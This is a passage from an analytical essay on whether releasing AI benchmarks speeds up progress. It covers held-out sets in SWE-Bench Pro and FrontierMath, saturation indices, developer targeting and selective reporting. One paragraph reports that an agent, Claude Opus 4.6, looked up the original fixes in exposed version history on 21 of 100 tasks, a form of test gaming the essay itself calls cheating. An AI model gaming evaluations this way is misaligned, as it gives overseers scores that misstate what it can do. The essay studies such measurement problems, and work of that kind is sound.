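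The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark. The best score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so exposure could in principle account for the whole rise. But OpenAI didn't estimate how much exposure had added, and exposure may also have helped earlier models solve some of the same tasks.

A hidden set of tasks from similar open-source projects would have helped separate exposure caused by the release from exposure to code that was already public. Models could have been exposed to the underlying code for both sets, but the release would have led to extra copies and discussion online only for the public tasks.

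### SWE-Bench Pro and its three sets

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has hidden parts, as a replacement. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) divide 1,865 programming tasks from 41 projects into three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can see the tasks and the scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale AI keeps both the tasks and the scores private |
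| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from startups | Scale AI keeps the tasks private but publishes scores |

The held-out set is the better comparison for studying the effect of release because Deng and colleagues built it to mirror the public set, and its underlying code is also on the open web. A gap between scores on the two sets would therefore come mainly from the release or from chance differences between projects. They are keeping the held-out set for future checks of overfitting, and its scores do not appear on the public leaderboards.

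Scores are lower on the commercial set. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, treats the drop as a sign that unseen code gives a more realistic measure of how well models generalise. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of business codebases. Both explanations could be right, and we can't tell from one model's scores how much each contributes.

Models from before the release can serve as a baseline, as they do with a fresh copy. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were already available when SWE-Bench Pro came out in September 2025. The gap between their public and hidden scores reflects the difference in difficulty between the two sets of tasks, plus any benefit from having already trained on the open-source code. If the release added exposure, later models should have a larger gap. The later models' scores on the commercial tasks, shown below, come from Morph, which sells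 AI coding tools. Morph copied them from Scale AI's leaderboard in September 2026.

| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (before release) | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 (before release) | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 | 0.63 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 | 0.41 |
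| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 | 0.41 |

The average gap grew from 6.6 to 10.2 percentage points, but in log-odds it hardly changed, from 0.42 to 0.41. Log-odds are the fairer comparison because the later models score much closer to 50%, and on that scale there is no sign that the release added exposure. This doesn't rule out an effect. The difference between the two averages has a cautiously estimated standard error of about 0.2 in log-odds, so an effect of up to ten percentage points could go undetected.

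Comparing scores from runs with different limits can make the effect of exposure look much larger than it is. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 42.7% on the current public leaderboard and 9.1% on the commercial one. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* page, the public runs allowed 250 turns with no limit on cost. The older commercial scores seem to come from runs that stopped after 50 turns. GPT-5's public score rose from 23.1% in the early runs to 41.8% in the later ones.

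The tasks themselves are also in doubt. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), after estimating that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Leading models' pass rate on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Human reviewers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken, including 9.4% whose main fault was weak tests, which make a task easier. If models had failed all the other broken tasks, no score could have exceeded about 75%. Some of the passes above that level must have involved requirements that a model guessed, remembered or looked up.

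According to Morph, a fault in the scaffold behind the four later results in the table left each project's full version history accessible, so an agent could look up the original fix during the test. One user found that Claude Opus 4.6 did this on 21 of 100 tasks. Scale AI hasn't said whether its published results used a corrected scaffold. This kind of cheating raises scores even when the model hasn't seen the fixes in training, and it would distort the comparison if the history was available in only one of the two sets of tasks.

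In September 2026, Scale AI released a checked public set of 642 tasks. Anyone who compares it with the commercial set should confirm that the commercial tasks have had the same check, because repairing only the public tasks will itself create a gap in scores.

### FrontierMath, where one developer has access

Epoch AI keeps nearly all of FrontierMath's problems private, but OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, can see many of them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and has the solutions to all but a holdout set of about 50, for which it gets only the questions. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Epoch AI says that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. OpenAI also has 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, a harder set added later, and Epoch AI withholds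 the other 20 completely.

Comparing these parts tests whether access helped OpenAI. It says little about publication, because other developers could see neither part.

| Model | Problems whose solutions OpenAI has | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, solved in either of two runs | 11% of 28 | 25% of 20 |

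Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that neither of GPT-5.4's differences between public and holdout problems is statistically significant. The 10-point gap in Tiers 1–3 has a standard error of about 7.5 points, mostly because the holdout is small.

In Tier 4, the models did better on the held-out problems, which OpenAI had not seen. The results for the two older models come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's about 3% of the time. The other two models' results add little independent evidence because those models were tested on the same 20 problems. The gap may also arise because the held-out problems are easier.

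Errors in the problems could also be responsible. Of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, including two public ones, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* corrected 12 and removed another 7 in June 2026. The scores in the table predate this revision. If more of the faulty problems were among the 28 that OpenAI had, they would have lowered its models' scores on that part.

Anthropic and Google had access to neither part, so their models' scores on each part would show how much the two differ in difficulty.

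### How hidden questions leak

To test a closed model, researchers have to send every question to its developer's servers. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that the developer could log the questions and later train on them. They contrast this with the SAT, the American college admissions test, whose questions a student is unlikely to memorise or share widely. When Epoch AI manually ran GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath through the ChatGPT website, it sent OpenAI the 20 Tier 4 problems it had been withholding from the company, though not their solutions.

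Scores on a hidden test also leak information about it. Suppose a team submits 20 equally good versions of a system to a hidden test of 100 questions. If each version has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, the best of the 20 will score about 59%. The team gains nine points without seeing any of the questions. ARC-AGI-2's contest leaderboard gave entrants a score after each submission. The competition site Kaggle also gives feedback during a contest, but limits the problem by basing the final ranking on a separate hidden set.

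Leaks like these raise scores on the hidden part, which narrows the gap and makes exposure to the public questions look less important than it is. A study should therefore report who had access to each part, how often researchers ran it on each developer's models, and what scores the developer received.

### A comparison of 60 benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (ICML 2026) compares whole benchmarks, 56 public and four hidden. The researchers took candidates from widely cited papers and from large developers' reports, keeping those from the reports only if they appeared in at least five. They then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. A team of 23 recorded each benchmark's properties, and the study relates saturation to 14 of these properties, including age, number of questions, answer format and whether the test data are public.

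The study calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score anyone can reach. It measures this with an index based on the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is 1 when the top five models are tied and approaches 0 as the top model's lead grows.

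On MATH-500, for example, the best model scores 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. The study puts the standard error at 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. That standard error is unusually large for a test with 500 questions because the study's formula uses the square root of the number of questions, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. With the actual number, the standard error is 0.7 points and the index falls to 0.14, which moves MATH-500 from the study's "very high" category to "low". The benchmarks rank in a fairly similar order under both versions (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stay in the same category out of the study's five.

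By the study's index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks up to two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. The average index was 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle group and 0.60 in the oldest, but this trend was not statistically significant.

The researchers then fitted one regression with age, number of questions, measures of adoption, public access, answer format and several other properties. It accounted for 88% of the variation in the index. Age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors, and public access had no reliable association with the index. The result for number of questions partly follows from how the index is calculated, because the same scores on a larger test give a smaller standard error and so a lower index. A regression with this many properties can also fit 60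 benchmarks closely but predict new ones poorly.

Public and hidden benchmarks had similar indices, with no statistically meaningful difference. The researchers rejected their hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster. They advise builders not to rely on hidden test data alone to keep a benchmark useful.

### Why four hidden benchmarks are too few

Four hidden benchmarks can't support a firm conclusion. Suppose the index has a standard deviation of 0.35 among benchmarks of each kind. This is an assumption, but a reasonable one for a scale from 0 to 1, where an even spread would give 0.29. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then:

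0.35 × √(1/4 + 1/56) = 0.18

To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, the true difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.5. That is half the scale and more than five times the difference between the oldest and youngest groups. If hiding the questions lowered the index by 0.2, a study like this would detect it only about one time in five, although a drop of that size would matter a great deal to someone building a benchmark.

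The main problem is the shortage of hidden benchmarks. Thirty benchmarks of each kind would reduce the detectable difference to about 0.25, and detecting a difference of 0.2 would take nearly 50 of each. The regression can't make up for this, because it relies on the same four hidden benchmarks and has to separate the effect of secrecy from everything else unusual about them.

Sorting benchmarks into public and hidden groups also ignores a lot of variation. For example, ARC-AGI and FrontierMath, both among the 60, are each partly public and partly hidden.

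### Clustering is a poor measure of speed

The index measures how close together the top models' scores are, not how fast they improve, so even a precise result would not settle whether releasing questions speeds up progress. If all five top models rose from 20% to 70% in a year and stayed within a point of each other, the index would be close to 1 throughout. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%.

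A release effect could lower the index. Suppose the best model scores 60% on a 500-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 50%, which gives an index of 0.63. One developer then works hard on the benchmark and raises the top score to 80%. The index falls to 0.01, so the benchmark looks far less saturated just after its release has had a large effect. If the other developers catch up a year later, the index rises again.

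A benchmark's age is no better as a measure of exposure, because general progress would also leave older benchmarks more saturated. The study suggests that older benchmarks are more saturated because developers have spent longer optimising for them, but it acknowledges that its data do not identify the cause.

A stronger study would apply difference-in-differences to public and hidden tests of the same age and subject. That requires running older models on the hidden tests, which only the tests' owners can do.

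### Hidden tests still announce a target

Truong and colleagues distinguish a benchmark's content (the questions, answers and scoring rules) from its design (the ability it is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so). They recommend hiding the content and publishing the design, because secret questions are harder to game and a public design lets outsiders judge whether the test is any good.

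As with ARC-AGI-2, developers still have a public target under this arrangement, and the benchmark still gets publicity. This is also true of SWE-Bench Pro. Only Scale AI and its partners can see the 276 tasks in its commercial set, but developers can learn how the benchmark works from 731 public ones.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* in fact explains its own result along these lines. Secrecy does not prevent scores from converging, it suggests, once the general character of a test becomes widely known. That may be true, but similar results on public and hidden tests would also appear if releasing a benchmark had no effect at all. Suppose scores on both kinds rise by 0.14 in log-odds a month after release. Here are two explanations that fit equally well:

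| Explanation | Public test | Hidden test with a public design | Test that nobody has announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release has no effect | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| The announced target adds 0.04 a month and the public questions add nothing | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The explanations differ only in the last column. If the first is right, builders can publish without worrying about acceleration. If the second is right, a year of work towards the target moves progress forward by nearly five months (12 × 0.04 / 0.10), whether or not the questions are hidden.

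Distinguishing them therefore requires a test whose design is also secret. Scale AI publishes the broad categories of task that its private leaderboards cover, even though Truong and colleagues place these leaderboards among the most secretive. An unannounced test would still miss any part of the effect that spills over to other tests.

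## Measuring how strongly developers target a benchmark

Announcing a benchmark as a target can speed up progress on it only if developers work towards it, and they ignore most benchmarks. Suppose ten benchmarks come out in the same month and developers work towards only two, whose scores each rise by an extra 0.10 in log-odds a month. The average effect across all ten is 0.02 a month, which is too small to detect with a year of scores, even though the effect on those two is large.

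Researchers can avoid averaging the effect away by measuring targeting, the effort a developer spends on raising its score on a particular benchmark. They then treat it as a dose, as a medical study might compare patients on different amounts of a drug. The simplest regression has one row per benchmark:

extra speed-up = a + k × targeting + error

The extra speed-up is the difference-in-differences estimate of the change in slope. The coefficient k is the extra speed-up for each unit of targeting. The constant a is the effect of a release that no developer responds to, which should be close to zero unless the questions get into training data by accident.

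If progress speeds up more on heavily targeted benchmarks than on neglected ones, fewer rival explanations remain. For example, the arrival of reasoning models could produce this pattern only if they sped up progress more on the targeted benchmarks. They may have done so, because developers favour mathematics and coding, where reasoning helps most. The comparison should therefore be between benchmarks in the same subject. An estimate of how the speed-up varies with targeting is also more useful to a benchmark builder, who may have some idea whether developers will target a new test.

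How strongly developers target a benchmark is hard to measure. Random errors in the measure bias the estimate of k, the effect of targeting on progress, towards zero. If half of the variation in the measure is noise, the estimate will be about half the true value.

### Launch posts, technical reports and citations

The easiest sign of targeting to count is which benchmarks a developer chooses to report when it announces a model. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025 and found 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most popular benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, the tenth most popular in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

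Baack and colleagues rank benchmarks by the square root of (number of developers × number of releases), because a plain count of announcements gives too much weight to developers that release many models. A benchmark that two developers highlight in a total of 32 releases scores 8, the same as one that eight developers highlight in one release each.

A developer that highlights a benchmark wants the public to judge its model by that score, but it may not have trained for the test and might have run it only once, a week before launch. Developers may also pay attention to tests that they leave out of their announcements. Baack and colleagues did not count model cards, the longer documents that describe a model's testing and safety, and they expect that developers run many more tests internally than they show.

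Developers also helped build 36 of the benchmarks they used on their own models. They knew what these benchmarks contained before release, so they could have started working towards them before release too.

The date when a developer first reports a score on a benchmark helps show how quickly it took up the test. Of the benchmarks in the 2025 announcements, 28.1% had come out that year, so developers can start reporting a new test within months. But they start working on a test before they first report a score, and outsiders can't tell how long before. Errors in release dates also distort estimates of the time between release and first report. Baack and colleagues describe SWE-bench Verified as by far the most widely adopted benchmark of 2025, but OpenAI had announced it in August 2024, which gave it a head start of more than four months over benchmarks released in 2025.

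Technical reports and model cards cover more tests than launch posts do. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, the study that found no clear difference in saturation between public and hidden benchmarks, drew on 61 such documents from January 2022 to November 2025, which contained 190 benchmarks. It also counted citations. These are easy to collect, but they measure attention from researchers, including a benchmark's critics, and are weak evidence of what developers do.

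Benchmarks with more citations were more saturated, but older benchmarks tend to have more citations and more saturation. After controlling for age, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found no significant association for any of its measures of adoption:

| Measure of adoption | Correlation with saturation (ρ) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Growth in citations | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Appearances in technical reports | 0.05 | 0.73 |

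This is weak evidence that targeting has no effect. With 60 benchmarks, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.3. Benchmarks taken from that source also needed at least five reports to be included, which excluded many of the least targeted tests and reduced the variation in targeting. Developers may stop reporting a test once it is saturated, which would hide a positive association. The saturation index is also a poor measure of the pace of progress.

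### Training data and purchased training tasks

Measures based on training come closer to what developers do. Developers can target a benchmark through their choice of pretraining data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* tested this by training more than 500 models, using between 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP for each. It compared models trained on web pages chosen because they resembled the training questions of ten standard benchmarks with models trained on DCLM-Baseline, a strong existing selection of web pages. Targeting raised scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, and on average it helped as much as using 2.1 times the compute.

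A 2.1-fold increase in training compute is equivalent to about 2.6 months of progress, which is a moderate effect. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability rises by about 0.16 units when training compute grows 2.7-fold, so a 2.1-fold increase would raise it by about 0.12 units. They estimate that capability rises by an average of 0.55 units a year. The conversion is rough because it applies an estimate of general capability to small models and ten particular tests.

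The baseline itself involved some targeting, since its makers had tried different ways of selecting pages and compared the resulting benchmark scores. The factor of 2.1 therefore compares deliberate targeting with milder targeting, and the full effect is probably larger. Part of the benefit carries over to other tests. When the researchers targeted 39 different benchmarks, the models matched or beat the baseline on the original ten. Models trained for the ten did best on those tests but were worse at other things.

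An experiment like this can measure the effect of a known amount of benchmark-targeted training data, but it can't show how much a company chose to use, because developers of leading models rarely publish how they select their data.

Developers can also buy training tasks that resemble a benchmark. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a grader rewards the successful attempts. The model works in an environment, such as a copy of a code project or an imitation spreadsheet program. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that sell environments. In one common type of environment, the model must fix a bug so that a project's tests pass, as in SWE-bench Verified. Most interviewees who discussed prices said a task costs $200 to $2,000. At those prices, 500 new tasks, the number in SWE-bench Verified, would cost $100,000 to $1 million.

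Some data sellers advertise their products' connection to specific benchmarks. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* lists coding tasks that are "Compatible with SWE-bench out of the box" and other products named after the public benchmarks Toolathlon and GDPval. Surge AI promises "Published gains on public benchmarks" and lets some customers pay only if the data improve the measures they care about. As a sales page, this is evidence of what is for sale, but not of who buys it or how well it works.

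Researchers studying benchmark releases would ideally know how many tasks of a given kind each developer bought, and when. But Barber and Denain describe a mostly private market. Exclusive contracts cost four to five times as much as ordinary ones, and sellers often don't know whether a customer uses their tasks for reinforcement learning or in some other way. Some developers build environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret. Researchers could record when sellers first offer tasks modelled on a new benchmark, but this would give one date for the whole industry and wouldn't show which developers bought more of those tasks.

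### Developers' statements and models' behaviour

People who have worked at AI companies sometimes describe targeting openly. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that researchers want a new model's test results to look great at launch, so they "take inspiration from the evals" when designing its training. He thought they often did this without meaning to. If so, a survey that asked developers which benchmarks they target would miss some of the targeting. Statements like his are evidence that targeting happens, but they rarely include a specific benchmark, a date or an amount of effort.

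Researchers can also look for signs of targeting in the models themselves. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 open speech-recognition models in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*. They worked mainly with VoxPopuli, a benchmark of speeches in the European Parliament whose official transcripts contain many errors. For example, a speaker might say "Thank you, Mr President" where the transcript has only "Mr President". A model then scores higher if it makes the same omission than if it transcribes the speech accurately.

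Lebryk and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing the transcripts with the output of four accurate models and marking the places where all four disagreed with the transcript in the same way. They marked 1,113 errors in 745 clips. People had also checked a sample of these, and they confirmed 93% of the marked errors in it. In another test, the researchers silenced a number in the recording and checked whether the model still wrote the correct one.

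The highest-scoring models often reproduced the errors and filled in words they could not have heard. They did this less on new recordings from June 2026, which the researchers collected using the benchmark's original procedure. The behaviour is therefore partly specific to the benchmark's own recordings and speakers.

This method doesn't depend on what developers disclose, but it measures the result of training rather than the effort behind it. In a widely used version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the speakers in the test set also appear in the training set, so a developer could produce some of this behaviour just by training on the published training data. The method also misses targeting that makes a model better at the task in general, which is the kind that matters most to critics of publication.

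### Comparing reported and unreported benchmarks

Ho and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether targeting raises scores, the one that found a gap of 0.12 capability units. They searched blog posts, papers and videos from eight developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral) and called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of the developers had reported a score on it at least once. By this rule, 26 benchmarks were optimized-for and 15 were not.

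The unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so comparing average scores on the two groups would be misleading. Ho and colleagues therefore kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later. This left nine optimized-for benchmarks to compare with the ten unreported ones that had scores for the most models. They estimated the models' capabilities separately from each group, using their common scale, which adjusts for differences in benchmark difficulty.

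Two estimates are comparable only if they have the same zero point and the same unit. The method normally sets both by choosing one benchmark as an anchor and fixing its difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. Each benchmark belongs to only one group, so Ho and colleagues added the anchor to the other group as well. They repeated the comparison with each benchmark as the anchor in turn. They report 20 anchors, although the two groups have nine and ten benchmarks, for a total of 19.

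The optimized-for group is ahead by an average of 0.12 units across the anchors. This equals about 2.6 months of progress, or between 2.1 and 3.2 months allowing for uncertainty in the yearly pace.

To test whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers kept each anchor in both groups and divided the other benchmarks at random, 100 times per anchor. Random groups often differed by as much as the real ones. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the anchor, and averaged 0.22. If the random gaps are roughly normally distributed, the real gap would have needed to be about 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months, to be statistically significant. The test could therefore easily miss an effect of two or three months.

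The method has other limitations. Restricting the data to recent benchmarks removed 17 of the 26 optimized-for benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, which developers have had the most time to prepare for. Including the anchor in both groups makes them more alike and probably shrinks the gap.

A more serious problem is that the method can't detect a benefit that all models share. In the equation log-odds = α(C − D), suppose α is 2 and preparation raises every model's log-odds on a benchmark by 0.5. Lowering the benchmark's estimated difficulty, D, by 0.25 fits the new scores just as well, without changing the models' estimated capabilities, C. To detect this kind of benefit, a study has to estimate the benchmark's difficulty using only models whose developers could not have prepared for it, such as those from before its release.

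The label "optimized-for" is also crude. A benchmark that one developer mentioned once counts the same as one that every developer reports with every model. This seems to matter, because in the counts from Baack and colleagues, most highlighted benchmarks were highlighted by only one developer each. Labelling such a benchmark optimized-for groups the developer that may have tried to raise its score with others that probably did not. Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, also counts as optimized-for, although a developer may report results on such a test to warn about a risk.

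A better design would measure targeting separately for each developer and compare each model's score with the score predicted from its general capability. In this invented example, only developer A targets the first of two coding tests, and neither developer targets the second. The figures show how far each developer's models score above the prediction, in log-odds.

| | Test that A targets | Test that neither targets | Difference |
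|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Developer B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The estimated effect of A's targeting is 0.20. Comparing with the second test removes A's general strength at coding from the estimate, and comparing with developer B removes anything that makes the first test easier for everyone. The estimate would be too low if B copied A's methods, and too high if A was already unusually good at the first test and chose to target it for that reason.

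### Developers report the tests on which they do well

The last possibility is a problem for every measure based on developers' reports. Researchers who use these measures assume that targeting leads to high scores, but developers also report tests because they scored well on them.

Luck alone can produce a large gap. Suppose a developer runs a new model on 20 benchmarks without having trained for any of them, and the scores vary around their expected values with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds. If the developer publishes the ten best results relative to expectation, those will average about 0.23 above their expected values and the other ten about 0.23 below. The gap of 0.46 equals more than three months of progress at 0.14 a month.

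Developers can also choose which version of a model to test. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This raises the reported scores without improving any single model.

The individual scores that developers publish may still be accurate. Epoch AI compared eight models' published scores on GPQA Diamond with its own results and found no significant difference for any of them. On average, the published scores were 0.7 points higher, with a standard error of about 1 point. The ten-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore seems unusual. But the comparison covers only one popular benchmark and one model per developer, and accurate scores can still mislead if developers leave out the low ones.

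Reverse causation can also hide an effect. Developers may work hardest on tests where their models do badly, since those show what needs fixing. Heavily targeted tests would then start with low scores, and a study that compared scores at one point in time could wrongly conclude that targeting has no effect or even lowers scores.

### Separating targeting from good results

One remedy is to use earlier reports. If a developer highlights a benchmark in the spring and releases its next model in the autumn, luck in the autumn score can't have influenced the spring choice. The study should compare the autumn score with a prediction from other tests, not with the spring score, which was probably lucky. In the example above, measuring the gain from the spring score would understate it by 0.23 on average. Using earlier reports does not correct for lasting strengths, however. A developer whose models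 have always been good at coding will keep highlighting coding tests and doing well on them.

Another remedy is to use only scores from independent testers who run every model on every benchmark. Bad results then stay in the data, and test conditions can be the same for all models. But this excludes a lot of data. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported scores. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A study would probably have to run many of the tests itself.

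Independent scores measure how well a model does on each test, but the developer still decides which tests to highlight and may choose those that suit its models.

The economist James Heckman developed a statistical correction for data that are missing for a reason. It uses one equation for whether a score appears and another for the score. To work well, it needs an instrument, something that affects whether a developer reports a score but has no other connection with the score. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applied the correction to published benchmark results without an instrument. Of 13 attempts, 8 failed, and the other five had conflicting results on whether authors tend to report their better or their worse scores. The paper suggests conference page limits and dataset release dates as possible instruments. Release dates won't work here, because a study of how releases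 affect scores can't assume that they have no effect.

Changes to a leaderboard's contents are more promising. When a popular leaderboard adds a benchmark, developers have a new reason to work on it, and the decision to add it does not depend on any one developer's results. Hugging Face replaced the tests on its Open LLM Leaderboard in June 2024. The second version, as Reuel and colleagues note, combines six separately maintained benchmarks. These included the hardest problems from MATH, public since 2021, and BBH, public since 2022. For these two, the increase in targeting came years after release, so a study could separate its effect from that of publishing the questions.

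Researchers would compare progress before and after the change on the added tests and on similar public tests that the leaderboard left out. They could do the same for the tests it dropped, where a slowdown would be further evidence that targeting matters. Leaderboard maintainers tend to add tests on which models have room to improve and drop those that are nearly saturated, so progress might have sped up on the added tests and slowed on the dropped ones anyway. Matching the tests on their starting scores would reduce this problem. The results would apply mainly to developers of open-weight models, since those are the models the leaderboard ranked.

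## Tracing research effort after a dataset or contest appears

Companies rarely disclose how much effort they put into a particular benchmark, but academic researchers publish much of their work. If a release draws academics to a benchmark, some of them should start working on it before scores rise. A study can look for this shift by counting papers, or by asking practitioners what they would have done if the dataset or contest had never existed.

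### Counting papers

The number of papers that mention a new dataset always rises after its release, because almost nobody could have used it earlier. A more informative study applies difference-in-differences to paper counts instead of scores. It counts all papers on the task, whichever dataset they use, and compares the change in that count after the release with the change for similar tasks that did not get a new dataset.

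A steep rise in a dataset's use may have little to do with its release. Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2024), in *How Small is Big Enough?*, counted papers that mention well-known image datasets. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both came out in 2009, but the counts grew most after 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Four datasets accounted for most of the growth, and one of them, the MNIST set of handwritten digits, had been available since 1998. Its release probably doesn't explain a surge 14 years later. The success of deep learning in 2012 more likely drew researchers to whichever image datasets already existed.

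### Papers that used CIFAR-10

In their main analysis, Souza and colleagues test whether papers that used CIFAR-10 became more influential than papers that used similar datasets. They listed 46 tasks CIFAR-10 had been used for, found other datasets that shared at least one of those tasks, and searched papers' titles, abstracts and keywords for the datasets' names. Their final sample has 252 datasets and 28,393 papers from 2010 to 2022. The regression adjusts for year, field and publication type, as well as features such as the number of authors, the length of the reference list and the share of authors who work at companies.

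The table shows how many more citations papers received if CIFAR-10 was the only dataset they mentioned, compared with papers that did not mention it.

| Source of citations | 2010–2014 | 2015–2022 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | +100% | +44% | +52% |
| Scientific papers | +64% | −5% | −3% |

Only the two early figures and the 52% are statistically significant at the 5% level. The 52% has a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 112%. Since the average paper had 0.16 patent citations, it amounts to about one extra citation for every 12 papers. The advantage in patent citations was no longer significant when Souza and colleagues broadened the definition to include papers that mentioned CIFAR-10 alongside other datasets.

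These figures don't measure the effect of releasing a dataset. The comparison papers also used public datasets, so the regression can't show what would have happened if nobody had released CIFAR-10. Researchers also chose their datasets, and those with a promising new idea may have picked CIFAR-10 because its 60,000 tiny images are quick to work with. Souza and colleagues call their study "primarily descriptive" and note that they can't see which datasets researchers used while developing a model. They suggest that future studies look for sudden outside changes in which datasets are available.

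Their interviews give a more direct account of how CIFAR-10 might have mattered. Rob Fergus, who helped prepare the image labelling, was not sure that AlexNet would have happened without it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that researchers learned from CIFAR-10 how to train deeper networks, and that Alex Krizhevsky then applied those methods to ImageNet. But Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton, two of AlexNet's three creators, had also helped create CIFAR-10. They would have had the dataset even if they had kept it private, so AlexNet is better evidence for the value of building CIFAR-10 than of releasing it.

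Bengio's group is a better example of a release effect, because his students took up CIFAR-10, a dataset that others had made. The start of the effect is still hard to date, since Hinton had told them about the dataset before it came out.

### A few datasets attract most of the work

CIFAR-10 was the most used dataset on Papers with Code, a website that linked machine-learning papers to datasets, so a study of it examines an unusually successful dataset rather than a typical one. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which the dataset is named after and whose summer school students labelled it, helped fund the work by Souza and colleagues.

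Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used the same website to measure how unevenly researchers use datasets. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses they found in 26,535 papers. For each of 133 tasks, they also calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. For example, a task with four datasets, one used 70 times and the others 10 times each, has a Gini coefficient of 0.60 with their small-sample correction.

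The median task had a concentration coefficient of 0.60 by 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimate that concentration rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, though the trend was weaker in language processing. An article in Communications of the ACM reports that only eight datasets appeared more than 500 times in the papers Koch and colleagues collected, while most appeared in fewer than ten.

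A typical release therefore probably attracts little effort, and estimates based on famous datasets will overstate the likely effect of a new one. Researchers can avoid this bias by following every dataset released in a given period, including those that nobody adopted.

Koch and colleagues also found that researchers often borrow datasets from other tasks. In more than half of tasks, at least 57.8% of papers used a borrowed dataset. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation used a dataset designed for image generation. The number of papers using a dataset may therefore grow because researchers are using it for other tasks, even if work on its original task has not increased.

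Smaller fields differ in how much their research concentrates on a few datasets. *LAND* (2026) examined datasets for neuromorphic computing, which imitates features of the nervous system, and found that the concentration of new citations reached a record in 2025, with a Gini coefficient of 0.65. In contrast, *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) found 401 benchmarks in 152 papers on AI models for geographic data. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. Few releases in such a field would have enough users to study.

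### More papers may not mean faster progress

Researchers who take up a new task usually leave another one. Suppose a new dataset comes out and the number of papers on its task rises from 100 a year to 150.

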